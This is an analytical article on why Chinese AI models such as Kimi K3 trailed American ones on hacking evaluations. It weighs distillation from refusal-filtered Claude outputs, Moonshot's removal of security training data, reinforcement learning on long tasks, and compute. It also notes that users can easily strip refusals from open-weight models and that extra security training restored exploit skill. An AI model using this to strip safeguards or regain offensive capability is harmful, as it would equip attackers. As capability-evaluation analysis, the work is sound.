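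Kimi K3 was strong at programming. It scored 67.3% on the official leaderboard of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, according to Moonshot's model card. In Moonshot's October figures, reproduced in PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% and GPT-6 Astra 74.1% on the same benchmark, though the agent software may have differed.

### Small differences add up over a long attack

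Some of the summer pattern would have appeared even if Chinese models had no special weakness in hacking. The attack in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps. If a model completed each step with the same probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole attack would be p^32.

In July, the best-performing American model completed seven attacks in ten, which corresponds to a per-step success rate (p) of about 98.9%. K3 completed one in ten, which corresponds to about 93%. The two models would score only about 6 points apart on a test of single steps, yet the American model completes the attack seven times as often. These figures are rough because real steps differ in difficulty.

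Timing also matters, because American models only became good at building full exploits in April. A Chinese model a few months behind them would still have been poor at this in July.

Neither point explains why K3 was so much closer to the frontier in office work than in hacking.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. US officials and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

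A week after Moonshot released K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 for the model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release on 16 July. That is enough time to refine a nearly finished model on copied answers, but probably not to build one from them.

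In November two House committees reported on an investigation, begun in April, into possible unauthorised distillation and how American companies acquire Chinese models. The foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) states that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, one of the report's findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

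Evidence of harvesting does not show how much a model learned from what its developer collected. A few well-chosen answers could improve a model more than millions of others. The report also has a classified annex, so the public cannot see everything the committees relied on.

China rejected the July accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers were also sceptical, citing the lack of evidence and K3's own technical innovations.

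### Could copying leave a gap in hacking?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one possible link between the accusation and the test results. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but little serious hacking. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on ordinary benchmarks and still be unable to build exploits.

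Fable 5 refused every Cybench hacking puzzle when its safeguards were on, which supports the premise. Mythos was even harder to copy because, as Martin reports, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using it.

But other American models would have been more useful to a developer trying to copy them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about three-quarters of the same puzzles with its safeguards on. A developer could have collected many hacking transcripts from it, but few that showed complete browser exploits. The hypothesis therefore explains K3's failure on V8 better than it explains any general weakness in security.

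The Decoder also argues that the government tests support the hypothesis, because the institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. This is weak support, because K3 would have failed in the same way if Moonshot had copied nothing and was only a few months behind.

Microsoft AI (2026) argues more generally against copying in its technical report on the MAI-Thinking-1 model, saying that distillation is a faster way to acquire intelligence but produces a model that is harder to steer. The company advertises its model as trained without distillation, and its claim is a design principle rather than an experimental result. The claim also does not concern hacking.

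The biggest problem for the hypothesis is that GLM-5.3, released in August, did build full exploits for V8. The House committees themselves cite a finding that it builds complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public. If Z.ai could not have copied this skill from Mythos Preview, it probably developed much of it in its own training. Copying may still explain part of K3's profile, but Chinese developers soon learned to build exploits.

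### Moonshot removes the hacking data

K3.1 Pro allows a more direct test of the hypothesis, because Moonshot deliberately removed the security material from it and kept the general programming. Under the hypothesis, roughly the same thing happened to K3 by accident.

Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, reports that the company identified two sources of this skill. One was security content in the mid-training data, the selected material a model reads between its initial training and post-training. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

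It then ran an unpublished in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual defences on. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution in at least one of three attempts. For comparison, Moonshot also tested a build that had kept the security data. Constantin gives the scores, including one for DeepSeek's competing model:

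| Model | Score (%) | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |

All four scores correspond to whole numbers out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks without the data, and the released model solved ten more than K3. Two equally capable models could easily differ by two tasks (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.66), but a difference of ten is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.004).

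Giving each model three attempts could also make the effect of the removal look smaller. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, 90.5% within three attempts would mean a single attempt succeeds about 54% of the time, and 81.0% would mean about 42%. On those assumptions, the removal made the model fail noticeably more often on each attempt, even though it could still solve most tasks within three.

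If Moonshot's numbers are right, most of K3.1 Pro's skill at building exploits does not depend on the data the company removed. It most likely comes from general skill at coding and debugging, because much of building an exploit consists of reading a large program, forming a theory about why it behaves incorrectly and testing that theory. If so, developers would find it hard to make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking, and gaps in copied security data would matter less than the distillation hypothesis implies.

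The experiment does not show whether Moonshot copied anything. K3.1 Pro's general coding skill could come partly from Claude's answers. The removal was also incomplete, because K3.1 Pro starts from the same base model as K3 and so kept whatever that model learned about security in its initial training.

### What outsiders can check

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Anyone with enough computing power can run the released model on a public exploit test such as ExploitBench. But outsiders cannot check the 90.5% or the effect of the removal, because they have neither the in-house tasks nor the unfiltered build.

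Moonshot had reasons to present the removal as a success. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A larger drop would have suited that message better, so the modest one is more believable.

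Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 does not necessarily contradict this, because Moonshot compared models on building exploits, while AISI compared them on attacking networks.

K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Removing training data can make a model less skilled, but it does not teach the model to refuse. Removing data may still be a sensible choice for an open-weight model, since users can easily remove refusals, while restoring lost skill takes more work. But MopMonk AI's extra security training made a DeepSeek model much better at building exploits, which suggests that others could undo much of what Moonshot did.

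### More training on long tasks

Because K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model, comparing them shows roughly what later training can achieve. Moonshot AI says it used much more computing power for post-training and ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work at once. Franzen lists independent results from the testing company Artificial Analysis for both models:

| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 (%) | K3.1 Pro (%) |
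|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 13 | 67 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Security | 58 | 95 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | 58 | 73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions in many subjects | 47 | 52 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59 | 61 |
| CritPt | Physics | 23 | 25 |

The large gains are on tasks in which an agent acts, looks at the result and tries again, while scores for difficult knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. A network attack is a long sequence of such actions, so this pattern is consistent with K3 having stalled on The Last Ones mainly because it lacked practice at long tasks. Z.ai likewise greatly improved GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits without training a new base model.

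The comparison between K3 and K3.1 Pro is imperfect. PyTorchKR points out that if Moonshot removed security data from mid-training, K3.1 Pro cannot simply be the finished K3 with more reinforcement learning. Maier adds that Moonshot disclosed nothing about changes to the architecture, training data or computing power. The gains cannot be traced to anything more specific than more and better reinforcement learning.

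One of Moonshot's own results also fits less well with the idea that general coding skill drove the improvement in hacking. K3.1 Pro scored only about 5 points higher than K3 on the company's in-house test of long coding projects, but almost 48 points higher on the exploit test.

K3.1 Pro scored 39.4% on HLE-Diamond, a set of especially hard reasoning questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.8%. It was also 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra on command-line tasks in science, according to Moonshot's own figures. These weaknesses might help explain why K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy, the range with no planted route, where the OpenAI models succeeded by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. More practice may be enough for a model to follow a long planted route, but not to find a route that nobody knew existed.

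### Computing power

Reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of compute, because the model has to attempt each task many times and an attempt can take hours. A shortage of chips could therefore be why a Chinese developer does less of it.

A simple calculation shows how such a shortage could produce a lag. Microsoft AI describes its reinforcement learning as improving "log-linearly", which means that each doubling of training adds roughly the same amount to the score. Suppose that a Chinese developer has k times less computing power than an American one, that both use it equally well, and that both multiply it by g every year. The Chinese developer then reaches any given score later by:

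lag in years = log k / log g

If a Chinese developer has a quarter of an American developer's computing power, and both increase theirs tenfold every year, the Chinese developer lags by about seven months. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a developer could stay the same number of months behind while both sides keep improving. The lag grows if the American developer increases its computing power faster than the Chinese one does.

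The extent of Moonshot's chip shortage is disputed. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused the company of using chips that the US bars from export to China, and that Nvidia's CEO disagreed. If the official is right, Moonshot had better hardware than the export rules allow, so a shortage explains less of K3's gap.

A large base model may also allow developers to achieve more with the computing power they have. Applied Compute, which sells tools for customising models, trained a coding agent based on K3 for a long, difficult task. In less than a day, the agent reached a level that a model about a tenth of K3's size had needed several days to reach. The company says that larger models generally improve faster on new tasks. That would help explain how Moonshot improved K3 so much in about three months, although Applied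 Compute has a commercial interest in promoting K3 as a base.

A lack of computing power during the tests is a poor explanation for the uneven results. AISI and CAISI set the same token limit for every model on The Last Ones. Moonshot did not pay for K3's runs, so its supply of chips could not have stopped K3 partway through an attack.

### Keeping track of a long attack

Poor handling of long records could explain why GLM-5.2 did well on short tasks and stalled on long ones. It explains less about K3, which also failed on single V8 flaws.

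K3.1 Pro can read up to a million tokens at once, but a range attempt can involve 100 or 200 million, so the model still has to work largely from summaries, which may leave out important details of the attack.

K3.1 Pro may also make fewer factual errors than K3. On Moonshot's in-house stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. A false belief about which machine holds the database could waste hours of an attack, so fewer such errors might help on ranges. But Moonshot improved the model's handling of long records and its reinforcement learning at the same time, so K3.1 Pro's results don't show how much each change contributed.

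### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can overlap, since a company with fewer chips may do less reinforcement learning and may also copy more. But they lead to different expectations for the lag:

| Explanation | What should happen to the lag | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from filtered models | It grows in hacking as American companies tighten their filters, but not in other work | GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro improved at hacking despite the filters |
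| Too little reinforcement learning on long tasks | It shrinks on long attacks soon after a developer adds more training, even without a new base model | K3.1 Pro's gains fit well |
| Less computing power | It stays fairly steady across all demanding work, or grows if American computing power grows faster | The steady lag fits, but Moonshot's access to chips is disputed |
| Poor handling of long records | It is longest on network attacks and short on single exploits | GLM-5.2's stall fits, but K3's failures on V8 do not |
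| Choices about security data | It differs between companies and can change with a single release | MopMonk AI's gains fit, while Moonshot's removal had only a small measured effect |

AISI found in December that the lag had broadly held at four to seven months. This is some evidence against filters being the main obstacle, because Anthropic had restricted its strongest models throughout that period. It fits better with the explanation that two groups of developers are using similar methods and one is some months behind the other.

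On 8 December, Anthropic announced its newest restriction, which would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. If Chinese models depend heavily on Claude's answers, they should fall further behind in cryptography than in other kinds of hacking over the next few releases.

A controlled experiment would give a faster answer. A laboratory could train one copy of K3's public weights on long programming tasks with no security content and another on short security tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each. Practice at long tasks would be the better explanation if the programming copy improved more on AISI's ranges, and missing security data would be the better explanation if the security copy improved more.
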